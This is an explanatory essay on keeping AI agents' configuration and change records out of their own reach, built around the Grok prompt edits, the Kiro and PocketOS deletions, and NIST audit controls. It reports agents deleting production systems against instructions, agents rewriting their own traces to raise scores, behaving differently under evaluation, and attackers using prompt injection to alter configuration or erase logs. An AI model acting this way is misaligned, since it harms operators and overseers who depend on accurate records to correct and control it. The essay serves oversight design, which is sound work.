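# Storing AI agent configuration and change records where the agent cannot reach them

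## What an agent's configuration is and why investigators need its history

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Its behaviour depends on the model and on settings chosen by its operator (the organisation that sets it up and runs it). These settings, called the agent's configuration, are the model version, the standing instructions, the tools the agent may use and how freely it may use them. The operator can change most of them in minutes without retraining the model, so an agent that behaved well on Monday may have a different configuration on Tuesday. If the agent then does harm, investigators need a dated history that shows what the configuration was at that moment, who had changed it, and when. That history is of little use if the agent, or a person with something to hide, could have rewritten it.

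### The Grok incident of May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that users had asked about the streaming service Max, video games and baseball. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and the question "is this true?", and it replied with a paragraph on attacks against white farmers. By Thursday the replies seemed to have stopped, and the earlier ones had disappeared from X.

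xAI posted an explanation late that Thursday, which VentureBeat printed in full. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, according to the company, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. (xAI wrote "PST", although California keeps daylight time in May, so even the hour is a little loose.) The new text directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one had got around it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock.

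The statement did not include the text of the change, the name of the person or an account of how the edit got past review. The phrase "rogue employee", which CNN attributed to the company, comes from a reply that Grok generated under xAI's post, not from the statement. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI did not clarify whether the same edit also led to Grok's comments questioning the death toll of the Holocaust.

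Outsiders could check the bot's behaviour while it lasted. Golbeck saw that the replies kept making nearly identical points, where chatbot output normally varies, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them. That inference is sound, but it doesn't establish what the instruction was, where it was stored or who put it there. When Nolan and Smith (2025) asked Grok, in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, it attributed the replies to an instruction from "my creators at xAI". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got it to produce what it presented as the verbatim prompt, but warned that the model might have made the text up. Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, also reported a rival theory from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. Fraser thought the instruction was not in Grok's own system prompt but had gone to a separate component,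 which wrote a "Post Analysis" and fed it to Grok. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, which argued for publishing prompts, conceded in a footnote that, if so, publication would be beside the point.

The exact wording of the instruction stayed unknown. Outsiders had only xAI's word for when and where the edit was made, what the new text was broadly meant to do, that a review process existed and had been circumvented, and, by implication, that there had been only one edit. xAI's account may have been true, but xAI held all the evidence and had the most to lose from it. It had given a similar explanation in February 2025, when Grok was refusing to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that a co-founder then blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI did start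 publishing prompts, but a published prompt is weak proof of what ran. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a line xAI blamed for a later incident was missing from the published history.

### The parts of an agent

Fraser's theory is hard to follow without some idea of what surrounds a model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. It uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails, while United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word for all the software and operational configuration around the model. Investigators need a finer division because different people control different pieces, and each piece can go wrong on its own.

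The **model** usually comes from another company, the provider, which can change it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then flattered users excessively. The **system prompt** usually comes from the operator and can be oddly specific. OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent Codex forbid it to mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant (Willison, 2026), and if that line were deleted, Codex may start bringing up goblins again.

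The configuration also includes the **surrounding software**, which assembles the prompt, passes it to the model and handles the response. A second Grok incident, in July 2025, began in this software. The Grok team traced a run of offensive replies to an update of an "upstream code path", which had restored a set of discarded instructions. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The software also sends settings with each request, such as how long the model should reason before it answers, and reducing that time can make the same model seem less capable.

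**Tools** are the services the model can call. In Anthropic's example of an agent that handles travel expenses, the model can read a receipt without any tools but needs them to file it. **Permissions** limit what the agent can do with each tool. For example, a user may let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. **Guardrails** are checks that stop or hold an action whatever the model proposes. By default, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asks a person for authorisation before it does anything. With that default off, it may delete a database without anyone having approved it.

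These parts interact, which is a good reason to record them together. OpenAI wrote that the changes behind the flattering version of GPT-4o had each "looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists prompts, runtime images (the packaged software an agent runs in), tools, permissions and approval policies among the things an agent's baseline can include. The baseline lets engineers tie a result to one specific configuration and return to it when a change fails.

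### Configuration record, change record, activity log

Three kinds of record bear on an incident, and an investigator goes to each with a different question.

| Record | Question | In the Grok incident |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration record: a dated entry stating the full configuration in force from that moment | How was the agent set up? | The whole setup from 3:15 AM on 14 May, including any component that fed text to Grok |
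| Change record: a dated entry stating what someone changed, who did it, why, and with whose approval | Who changed the setup? | The edit, the account behind it, and the missing approval |
| Activity log: what the agent received, produced and did | What did the agent do? | The users' posts and Grok's replies |

Engineers in other fields have kept configuration and change records for decades. Quessada-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, summarises the standard practice for ordinary software as identifying the items that make up a system, controlling changes to them, accounting for their status, and auditing the result. These records are harder to keep for agents because more parties are involved. The provider updates the model, the operator edits the prompt, and a third company may run one of the tools. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for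 Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that under these conditions it is hard to hold anyone accountable without a shared, time-stamped record of changes and approvals.

Anthropic's investigation of its coding agent, Claude Code, shows why dated changes are useful. Users complained in the spring of 2026 that the agent had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a cost-saving measure with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so from outside they looked like one vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic could remove lines from the system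 prompt one at a time and rerun its tests to see what each line did. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the length limit on 20 April. According to the account that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI used the same method in July 2025 to find which three sentences of its prompt had caused the damage. This method requires the exact text, which Tufekci and Fraser did not have in May, so they could only guess.

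### Why an activity log is not enough

In December 2025, a cost-management feature of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, went down. Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters in February 2026, after the Financial Times had reported it, but the company and the newspaper's sources gave different causes. The sources said the feature was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same could happen with any developer tool. It told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

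Even a perfect activity log of that afternoon, with every command and response, would show a deletion that fits both accounts. To get further, an investigator would have to know what the engineer's role allowed and since when. If someone had widened it by mistake the week before, Amazon's version becomes much more credible. If AWS routinely gave its agents an engineer's full permissions, as the Financial Times reported, then the fault lies in a standing policy. The investigator would also need to know whether Kiro's default request for authorisation was on and, if not, who had switched it off. And if the instructions asked for a small repair and the agent deleted the environment anyway, the model's judgement was poor whatever the permissions were. An over-broad permission and a bad choice by the model can both be necessary for the same outage, although Amazon treats them as alternatives when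 it says "not AI".

In the spring of 2026, an agent from the coding company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small software company. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. It apparently ignored those instructions, and nothing in its permissions stopped it. But that conclusion depends on the instructions having been in force at the time, and without a dated configuration record, investigators would have to take the company's word for that. The agent's own "admission" is no better as evidence than Grok's was.

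A thorough activity log narrows the gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends logging the system prompt and the model's written reasoning along with its actions. An investigator could then read the instructions directly, but still could not tell from the log who wrote or approved them. The written reasoning also may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep change logs and system documentation as well. For example, if an agent works through a browser, screen snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

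Investigators also can't rely on rerunning the agent, because identical inputs need not produce identical traces. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) stress this point in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, which examines the traces that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, leaves on disk. A rerun is at best a sample of what the agent tends to do, and it represents the original agent only if the investigator can restore the old configuration. For OpenClaw's past settings, Gruber and Hilgert point to backup copies of its settings file. Comparing two copies can show that a setting changed between the times they were saved, but not who changed it or why.

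### What a trustworthy record needs

Investigators can rely on configuration and change records only if the records are unaltered and complete, and describe what actually ran. A record can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another.

In an unaltered record, each entry reads as it did when the system wrote it, or any later edit is at least detectable. If xAI had given a journalist an ordinary change history on 16 May 2025, the journalist could not have told whether an entry dated 3:15 on Wednesday morning was made then or typed in on Thursday.

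A complete change history is hard to keep because the most important changes often bypass the normal process. The Grok edit bypassed review, so a history written only by the review process would have been accurate but would have omitted that edit. A record can also leave out whole parts of the agent. Quessada-Vial compared five commercial and open-source platforms for running AI applications and found that all five keep versions of prompts, but none has a built-in way to keep a fixed baseline of the entire configuration. She has an interest in this finding because she is proposing a system to fill that gap. An investigator of the July 2025 incident who had only the prompt versions could have missed the code update that brought the old instructions back.

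The last condition concerns the difference between an agent's written configuration and what actually runs. Quessada-Vial distinguishes the configuration, which is the intended structure, from a run, which is one execution of it under particular conditions. The Claude Code bug of 26 March shows how the two can differ. Anthropic meant the software to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, even though the change had passed human review, automated review and several layers of tests. An entry copied accurately from the engineers' description, and never altered afterwards, would still have been wrong about what users were getting.

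## Why the agent must not control the record, and who should

An agent should have no power to add to, alter or erase the record of its own configuration. The case for this rests on three claims:

1. Agents hold working credentials for the systems they operate in.
2. An agent can alter whatever those credentials reach, through error, through instructions that someone has planted in its input, or in pursuit of a goal.
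3. A record that its subject could have altered cannot settle a dispute about that subject.

None of these claims requires a malicious agent. Each needs some qualification, and the last covers people as well as software.

### What an agent's credentials reach

A credential is a password, key or token that identifies whoever is making a request. An agent needs one to file an expense claim or restart a server, and operators tend to grant more access than the task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes one such scenario. A company gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool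 that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted account did all of it.

The agent can often reach the record too, since the easiest place to keep it is next to the agent. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their activity to a simple log file, which a malicious tool or skill (an add-on containing instructions) can overwrite. Operating systems protect their logs better. Linux, for instance, lets an administrator mark a file so that programs can add lines but not edit earlier ones. Configuration history can be just as exposed. Gruber and Hilgert point investigators to the backup copies of OpenClaw's settings, but these are on the machine where the assistant runs. An assistant with full access to that disk could presumably edit the copies along with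 the original.

Not every agent has this much access. An agent that can only search a product catalogue, through a service that accepts only searches, can't reach its record whatever goes wrong. But permissions tend to grow, so an operator that relies on narrow permissions has to recheck them each time it adds a tool.

### How agents come to alter records

An agent that controls the record can destroy it by mistake. Nothing suggests that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to hide anything, but if the company had kept its configuration history in the same database, the agent would have deleted that history too.

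In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both without any component malfunctioning, because its permissions allow the deletion even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. An outsider can get a similar result by prompt injection, placing instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

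Attackers may also target the configuration itself. *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, covers changes to the system prompt, the agent's knowledge sources and its tool settings. An attacker might redirect the agent's output to a malicious service, or switch off the setting that makes the agent wait for human approval. Such changes persist across runs and affect every agent that shares the configuration. The configuration record is then the main evidence of the attack. If the same credentials give access to both the configuration and the record, the attacker can restore the old settings afterwards and delete the entries for the hours in between.

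Finally, a record can interfere with an agent's goal. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they force restarts. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* that agents can delete or rewrite their own session records when someone asks them to, when a malicious skill tricks them, and without being asked when it improves their score.

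Two of the agencies' recommendations apply to the firewall scenario. Operators should isolate agents so that they have no write access to logs, and should require a person to review and approve any request to delete logs or audit records. The first measure would have prevented the deletion. The second depends on the reviewer, and a busy one might well have approved the request because the insider worded it to sound like housekeeping. The agencies also want operators to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, since an agent without write access could otherwise grant it to itself.

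*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over an agent can also erase the evidence.

### Why possible alteration is enough

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The short proof starts from two possible histories that leave identical records. If the disputed claim is true in one history and false in the other, a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable" in both.

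Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files, and the operator claims that a guardrail requiring human approval was on at the time. The record lists the guardrail as on, but that entry could be accurate or someone could have used the agent's credentials to rewrite it after the deletion. An investigator would read the same text in either case, so the record alone can't establish whether the guardrail was on.

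The proof depends only on whether a rewrite was possible, but real investigators also weigh how likely it was, so a record within the agent's reach still has some value. If the activity log shows that the agent never opened the record store that night, most people would believe the record. But they would be relying on the activity log, to which the same credentials may also have given access.

If an agent can write to its own record, investigators have reason to doubt the entries that incriminate someone as well as those that clear them. Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may leave out an action but never records one that it didn't take. That is a fair simplification for a company, which has little reason to forge evidence against itself. It is riskier for an agent, because a planted instruction could lead it to write a false entry that blames an employee.

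The same reasoning applies to people. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, warns that privileged users who are themselves the subject of an audit may make the audit information less reliable by "inhibiting audit activities or modifying audit records". Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 is an example of such a user. The record therefore has to be out of reach of the people who write prompts and deploy changes, as well as the agent.

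### Three objections

Investigators can rely on a tamper-evident record to reveal alterations only if the agent does not control all of it. The usual design is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short value computed from the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, the values after it no longer match. But an agent that controls the whole chain can recompute every later value, and the rewritten chain will then pass the check. Zhao therefore treats a chain as proof against later edits only if an independent party holds a reference point to compare it with.

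A hash chain also can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or never written. Zhao cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues that tested this by introducing 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's surrounding software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small and concerns activity logs, but the same limit applies to configuration records, because a chain protects only what someone has already put into it. If an agent deletes a tamper-evident record entirely, investigators may learn of the deletion, but they won't know what the configuration was. Tamper-evidence is still worth having in a separate store, as a check on the people who run it.

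A second objection, that most agents have no motive to falsify anything, is probably true of ordinary agents in ordinary conditions. But an agent can corrupt the record without a motive, through an error or planted instructions, and the people around it often do have one. An employee who has made an unapproved change can ask the agent to hide the evidence, as the insider did with the firewall logs. Companies routinely have one person approve a payment and another make it, without assuming that either is a thief. Keeping the record out of the agent's reach also helps an honest operator, which no longer has to prove that its agent didn't alter it.

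Cost is the more serious objection, and NIST's rules give it some support, because NIST evidently doesn't expect every organisation to pay for full separation. NIST sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact by how much harm a failure would do, and sets minimum safeguards for each level. According to Open Security Architecture's *AU-09 Protection of Audit Information*, only high-impact systems must keep audit records on a physically separate system, while limits on who may manage the logging apply from the moderate level up. No level requires two-person approval for deletion.

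Configuration records, however, cost less to store separately than activity logs. The agencies note that agents produce very large activity logs because they reason in long chains and handle a lot of context. A configuration record grows only when someone changes a setting, so storing it in a second place costs little. The main expense is staff. A company with three engineers can't have separate teams to run the agent and guard the record, but it can put the record in a separate account whose login one founder keeps and the agent never uses. That protects the record from the agent, though not from the founder. This is plenty for an agent that recommends recipes, but probably not for one that moves money or deletes data.

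### Four powers over the record

Control of a record consists of four powers: writing new entries, changing old ones, deleting them and reading them. Software often grants several at once. For example, the standard "readWrite" role in MongoDB, a widely used database, includes all four. The operator has to separate them, because each allows a different kind of damage if the wrong party holds it.

Even if an agent can't alter old entries, **write access** would let it add a false one, such as a statement that a named manager had approved its new permissions. It could also bury an important entry under thousands of trivial ones. The agent shouldn't write to this record at all. Reports about its own setup, such as a notice that a tool failed to load, belong in the activity log, where investigators will know to read them as the agent's own account.

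Someone who can stop new entries from being written can keep a change out of the record without altering any existing ones.

Nobody needs the power to change an entry. If an entry has the wrong date, someone can add a new entry that corrects it and refers to the old one. Investigators can then see both the mistake and when somebody noticed it.

Someone needs the power to delete entries, because the law or the operator's own policy may require old ones to be removed. This power should be as narrow as possible, and using it should require more than one person.

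**Reading** the record can do harm, even though it doesn't weaken the record as evidence. A system prompt may contain trade secrets, and a list of guardrails shows an attacker what to avoid. Different readers also need different parts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separate views of an agent's action record. Auditors would see the versions of the policies, the model and the surrounding software, the scope of the agent's credentials, and any overrides. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the stated basis for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy. A configuration record could be divided similarly.

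### Whether the agent may read its own history

There is a reasonable case for letting the agent read the record, since reading can't corrupt it. Users ask agents why they have started behaving differently, and an agent without access to its history can only guess, as Grok apparently did in May 2025. With access, it could answer, for example, that the operator had lowered its reasoning effort on 4 March. It could also notice that a permission it held on Monday was gone by Tuesday, and tell its operator instead of trying to work around the change.

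Letting an agent read its own change history carries several risks. A planted instruction may get the agent to disclose anything it reads, and the history holds every old prompt and the names of the people who approved each change. The history also contains discarded instructions, like those behind Grok's offensive replies in July 2025, and an agent that loads its old prompts to compare them reads those instructions again. A model may not reliably treat them as history rather than as orders. Anyone who can propose a change can also plant a new instruction in the field that gives the reason for the change, where the agent will later read it.

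Access to the history could also help an agent recognise a test. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation, and a history that shows which settings the operator uses for tests and which for real customers would make the two easier to tell apart. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is already weak evidence for investigators, and it is weaker still if the agent has read the record first and can fit its explanation to what the record shows.

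A middle course is to show the agent only its current configuration. This reveals little new, because the model already receives its system prompt and tool list with each request. The operator can add the permissions and limits the agent needs to know about and leave out monitoring details. A separate service should give the agent a copy, so that the agent never holds a credential for the record store. The drawback is that the agent can't say what changed overnight. If it can keep notes between sessions, it could save each day's configuration and gradually build its own history.

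For most agents, the better default is to show only the current configuration. The full history is mainly useful for diagnosing problems, and that can be done by a person or by a different agent that has read-only access and no part in the work being examined. An operator that wants its agent to explain past changes to users can write a short public list of them, as software companies already do.

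### Who gets which access

Each power over the record must be granted or denied to each of five roles: the agent, the recorder, the deployment pipeline, the administrator, and the investigator. The recorder is the component that writes entries to the record store, and it must be separate from the agent. The deployment pipeline is the automated process that puts approved changes into use. The administrator keeps the record store running, and the investigator examines the record after an incident.

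| Role | Write | Change | Delete | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | No | No | A copy of its current configuration |
| Recorder | New entries only | No | No | No, beyond confirming that an entry arrived |
| Deployment pipeline | No; it reports each change to the recorder | No | No | The current configuration |
| Administrator | No | No | Expired entries, with a second person's approval | Storage and error reports, not the entries |
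| Investigator | No | No | No | The full history, with a log of every read |

A team that neither builds nor runs the agent, such as security or internal audit, should own the store. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, responsible for protecting logs and making tampering evident. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent. A separate team inside the operator cannot protect the records from the operator itself, which is a reason to involve outsiders.

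NIST's catalogue contains most of the rules needed to put the table into practice. Control AU-9 covers protecting audit information, and CM-5 covers who may change a system. The catalogue dates from 2020, and NIST's August 2025 release changed neither control. NIST has also proposed versions of its controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

**Separate accounts and credentials** come first. Each role in the table needs its own account, and nobody should lend one to an agent. *Audit AI events*, from the software development platform GitLab, explains that GitLab's agents normally run under a service account, so the log records that account as the author and includes the name of the person who started the session. If the agent runs on a person's own access token, the log records the person as the author, which makes it harder for an investigator to separate what the person did from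 what the agent did.

AU-9 also advises separating the privileges for managing audit logs from other administrative privileges, so that fewer people can manage the logs. An optional part of the control limits selected privileged users to read-only access, because someone who can delete audit records can cover up what they have done.

**Add-only rights** implement the table's second row. Engineers at a US health-insurance business adopted the pattern in April 2026 for a log of changes to the records of members and (human) insurance agents. The accounts that write to the log may only read and add entries, and a separate account for auditors may only read them. The database itself rejects any other operation. The engineers decided against relying on their application never to issue an edit or delete command, because later code, possibly written by an AI model, might issue one by accident, and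 an attacker with the application's password could do so on purpose. A reviewer can check the arrangement by reading a short list of permissions instead of the whole application. One drawback is that the engineers can't remove their test entries.

**Two-person approval** appears in both NIST controls. Under AU-9, an organisation can require two authorised people to approve the deletion or relocation of audit records. Under CM-5, it can require two people to approve and carry out a system change, and both must be qualified to judge whether the change matches what the organisation approved. NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion less likely. If xAI had enforced such a rule in its software, no one could have changed Grok's prompt alone.

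AU-9 makes an exception when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. CM-5's text has no such exception, which is odd, since an operator is much more likely to need to change a harmful agent urgently than to delete its records urgently. A sensible rule would let one person stop an agent or reduce its permissions immediately and have a second person review the decision the next day. Expanding an agent's permissions can wait until two people have approved it.

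**Emergency access** lets someone repair the store when it breaks, but a person who can repair a database can usually edit it too. The insurance engineers restrict this access to an administrator credential that no application account holds and no settings file contains. They deliberately require it even for changing the format of old entries. Using such a credential should alert people other than the person using it, and the alert should go somewhere the credential can't access.

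**Logging reads** shows who has viewed which records. NIST's catalogue provides for recording the queries that users run on data sets containing personal information. It also describes a chain of custody, which documents who handled a piece of evidence and when. For a configuration record, a log of reads can show that someone looked up an agent's guardrails the evening before an attack, or that a witness studied the record before giving an account of events. Investigators shouldn't be able to edit this log, for the same reason that agents shouldn't be able to edit their own records.

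These measures protect existing entries, but the setting that turns recording on also needs protection. NIST counts audit log settings as part of the audit information that AU-9 covers. GitLab's beta feature stores the activity of AI agents rather than their configuration, but it raises the same question of who controls the setting. Storage is off by default, and an Owner or Security Manager can turn it on or off for a group of projects or a single project. A group can also lock the setting on or off so that its projects can't change it. Only an Owner of the top-level group can view the stored events, so that person can both read the record and stop it.

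Customers who run their own AI gateway, the software that passes requests to the model, must also set it to forward events, or GitLab's dashboard stays empty. An empty dashboard may therefore mean that no agent ran, nobody turned storage on, someone turned it off, or the gateway never sent anything. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a dated entry for every change to the storage setting, kept in a store that the Owner doesn't control. Locking the setting on at group level is safer, but the group's owner then controls it.

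### An agent that runs the cloud account

These measures all assume that a system the agent cannot override enforces its permissions. Some agents administer a company's cloud account, the rented space that holds its servers, databases and access rules. Suppose the record store is a database in that account, with add-only rights set up as in the table.

The add-only rule is a setting in the account that the agent administers, so the agent can grant itself the right to edit entries. It can also reset the password of a login that already has that right, delete the database and its backups, or shut down the recorder. A rule that explicitly denies the agent access to the store has the same weakness if the agent can edit the rule.

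One remedy is to take away the agent's power over permissions but leave its other powers in place. This follows the agencies' advice that agents should not modify their own privileges, and it suits an agent that mainly restarts servers and adjusts capacity. It works less well for an agent that creates new services, because each service needs its own permissions. Such an agent could create a service with access to the store and act through it, unless the operator also limits which permissions the agent can grant.

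The stronger remedy is to move the store to a second cloud account with different administrators and no credential that the agent can obtain. AU-9 has a similar optional requirement to keep audit records on a physically different system, so that an attacker who breaks into one system doesn't automatically get into the other. NIST lets the organisation decide how often to transfer records. If the recorder sends them once an hour, the agent can still reach up to an hour of entries, so the recorder should send each entry as soon as a change takes effect.

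The operator then has to check what controls both accounts. Companies often place all their cloud accounts under a single master account and let staff log in to all of them through one system. An agent that administers either the master account or the login system can reach the second account, so the separation holds only if the agent has no authority over either. If the agent needs that authority to do its work, the records should be stored with a different company.

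Even with a well-separated store, the agent can stop the recorder or cut its connection, since both run in the account it manages. This leaves earlier entries intact but prevents new ones from arriving. NIST's catalogue calls for an alert when audit logging fails, and lists shutting down the system as an optional further response. The alert should come from the second account, and for a powerful agent the operator should seriously consider suspending its credentials until recording resumes. However, a fault in the recorder would then halt the agent mid-task, possibly while it was trying to fix an outage.

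For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend giving the agent credentials only when it needs them and requiring human approval before it acts. This shortens the periods when these problems can occur. An agent could run with modest permissions most of the time and receive full administrator rights for twenty minutes, but only after a named person consents and an entry is made in the separate store.

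Some overlap may remain, for instance when only one person at a small company understands both accounts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that, where full independence is impossible, the operator state what the two sides share and what risk is left. Here, the operator could note in the record that one engineer administers both accounts, and that the agent could have interrupted recording but not edited earlier entries.

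## What a configuration record should contain

What belongs in a configuration record depends on what investigators will ask after an incident. An invented example shows the range of those questions.

### A refund paid at 09:30

An online furniture retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can look up orders and deliveries and refund a customer's card. Its system prompt allows refunds only for items that customers send back within 30 days or that arrive damaged, and requires the agent to pass requests above $200 to a colleague. At 09:30 on 3 March 2026, the agent refunds $1,400 for an undamaged sofa that the customer bought five months earlier.

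The retailer's record store holds eight configuration records for this agent (all times are UTC):

| Record | In force from | What the retailer changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January, 09:00 | Put the agent into service |
| 2 | 20 January, 14:30 | Added a tool for checking deliveries |
| 3 | 3 February, 10:15 | Moved to a newer version of the model |
| 4 | 11 February, 16:40 | Added the rule on damaged items to the system prompt |
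| 5 | 24 February, 13:05 | Lowered the temperature, which controls how much replies vary, from 0.7 to 0.3 |
| 6 | 3 March, 02:10 | Raised the refund limit in the system prompt from $200 to $2,000 |
| 7 | 3 March, 11:05 | Restored the limit to $200 |
| 8 | 5 March, 15:20 | Added a guardrail that holds any refund over $200 until a person approves it |

Record 6 was in force at 09:30, so the agent's instructions let it approve $1,400 without asking anyone. The refund still broke the 30-day rule, so the higher limit can't fully explain it. The retailer could easily have missed the change, because the limit was $200 on both Monday evening and Tuesday evening.

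### Possible causes and the evidence for them

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They adapt the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the final mistake back to the organisation's practices.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the model's training, the system prompt and the surrounding software, so the $2,000 limit is one. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an ambiguous request or a tool that fails. Here, the delivery tool may have returned the wrong date. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Perhaps the agent had the right date and misapplied the 30-day rule. (Ezell and colleagues use the label without assuming that agents think as people do.)

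A configuration record covers most system factors. It also covers some of the context, namely which tools the agent had and how much access each gave it. The delivery date and the agent's reasoning belong in the activity log.

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to state the exact version of the model and the system around it, the version of each tool, and runtime settings such as the temperature and the random seed (a number that fixes the chance element in a model's output). They also ask developers to keep change logs that record, for each new model version, the training data, feedback and learning methods used to produce it and any changes to the surrounding software.

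That scheme ties change logs to new model versions, so it would miss the change in record 6, which affects only a number in the prompt. Ezell and colleagues class system prompts as part of the activity log, which would preserve the $2,000 limit for as long as the log is kept. But activity logs contain customers' personal data, so companies often delete them quickly. In 2025, Anthropic's default was 30 days. If the retailer kept its logs for 30 days and found the refund in a May audit, the prompt would be gone. The configuration record should therefore also contain the full text of the prompt.

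### Approvals, waivers and attestations

Ojewale and colleagues start from a similar case, in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which version was serving that customer, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved them. They write that in many organisations the answers are scattered across build logs, configuration files and email threads.

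The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters report events from the tools that engineers already use. The store layer keeps the events in an append-only sequence. The use layer lets an auditor filter them by model or deployment and rebuild a timeline. Every event has the same core fields, including the time, system, actor, event type, and the model and deployment it concerns.

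An event called ServingConfigChanged covers changes to prompt templates, model settings, tool configuration and feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users). RolloutChanged covers changes in who gets the new version. People's decisions have event types of their own:

- An **Approval** authorises something, such as putting a version into service.
- A **RiskWaiver** permits a departure from the normal controls, for a limited time or purpose.
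- An **Attestation** is a person's statement that something is true, for instance that testing is complete.

Each of these names the person responsible, the reasons, what the decision applies to, any conditions, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment.

A configuration record should include any waivers, which are easy to leave out. In the refund case, record 6 has no approval, which looks like misconduct. But if a manager had signed a waiver allowing night staff to raise the limit during a backlog of returns, the employee was following the rules and the waiver was the mistake. Where there was no approval or waiver, the record should contain the word "none", because an empty field could also mean that the recorder failed.

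Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library that shows the design can run. They leave for future research whether auditors would reach better answers with the library.

### Why prompts and guardrail settings need their own store

Many operators already keep good records of their servers with tools such as AWS CloudFormation, which sets up cloud infrastructure from a written definition and can report when the infrastructure no longer matches it. Prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions are often not among the resources CloudFormation manages, so AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends a separate versioned store for them. Access to this store should be strictly limited, and changes to a live agent should require a documented reason and approval. Otherwise, someone may switch off a guardrail during an emergency and forget to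 restore it.

AWS also recommends taking regular snapshots of the development, testing and live configurations and comparing them. This is useful, but a nightly snapshot would have missed record 6.

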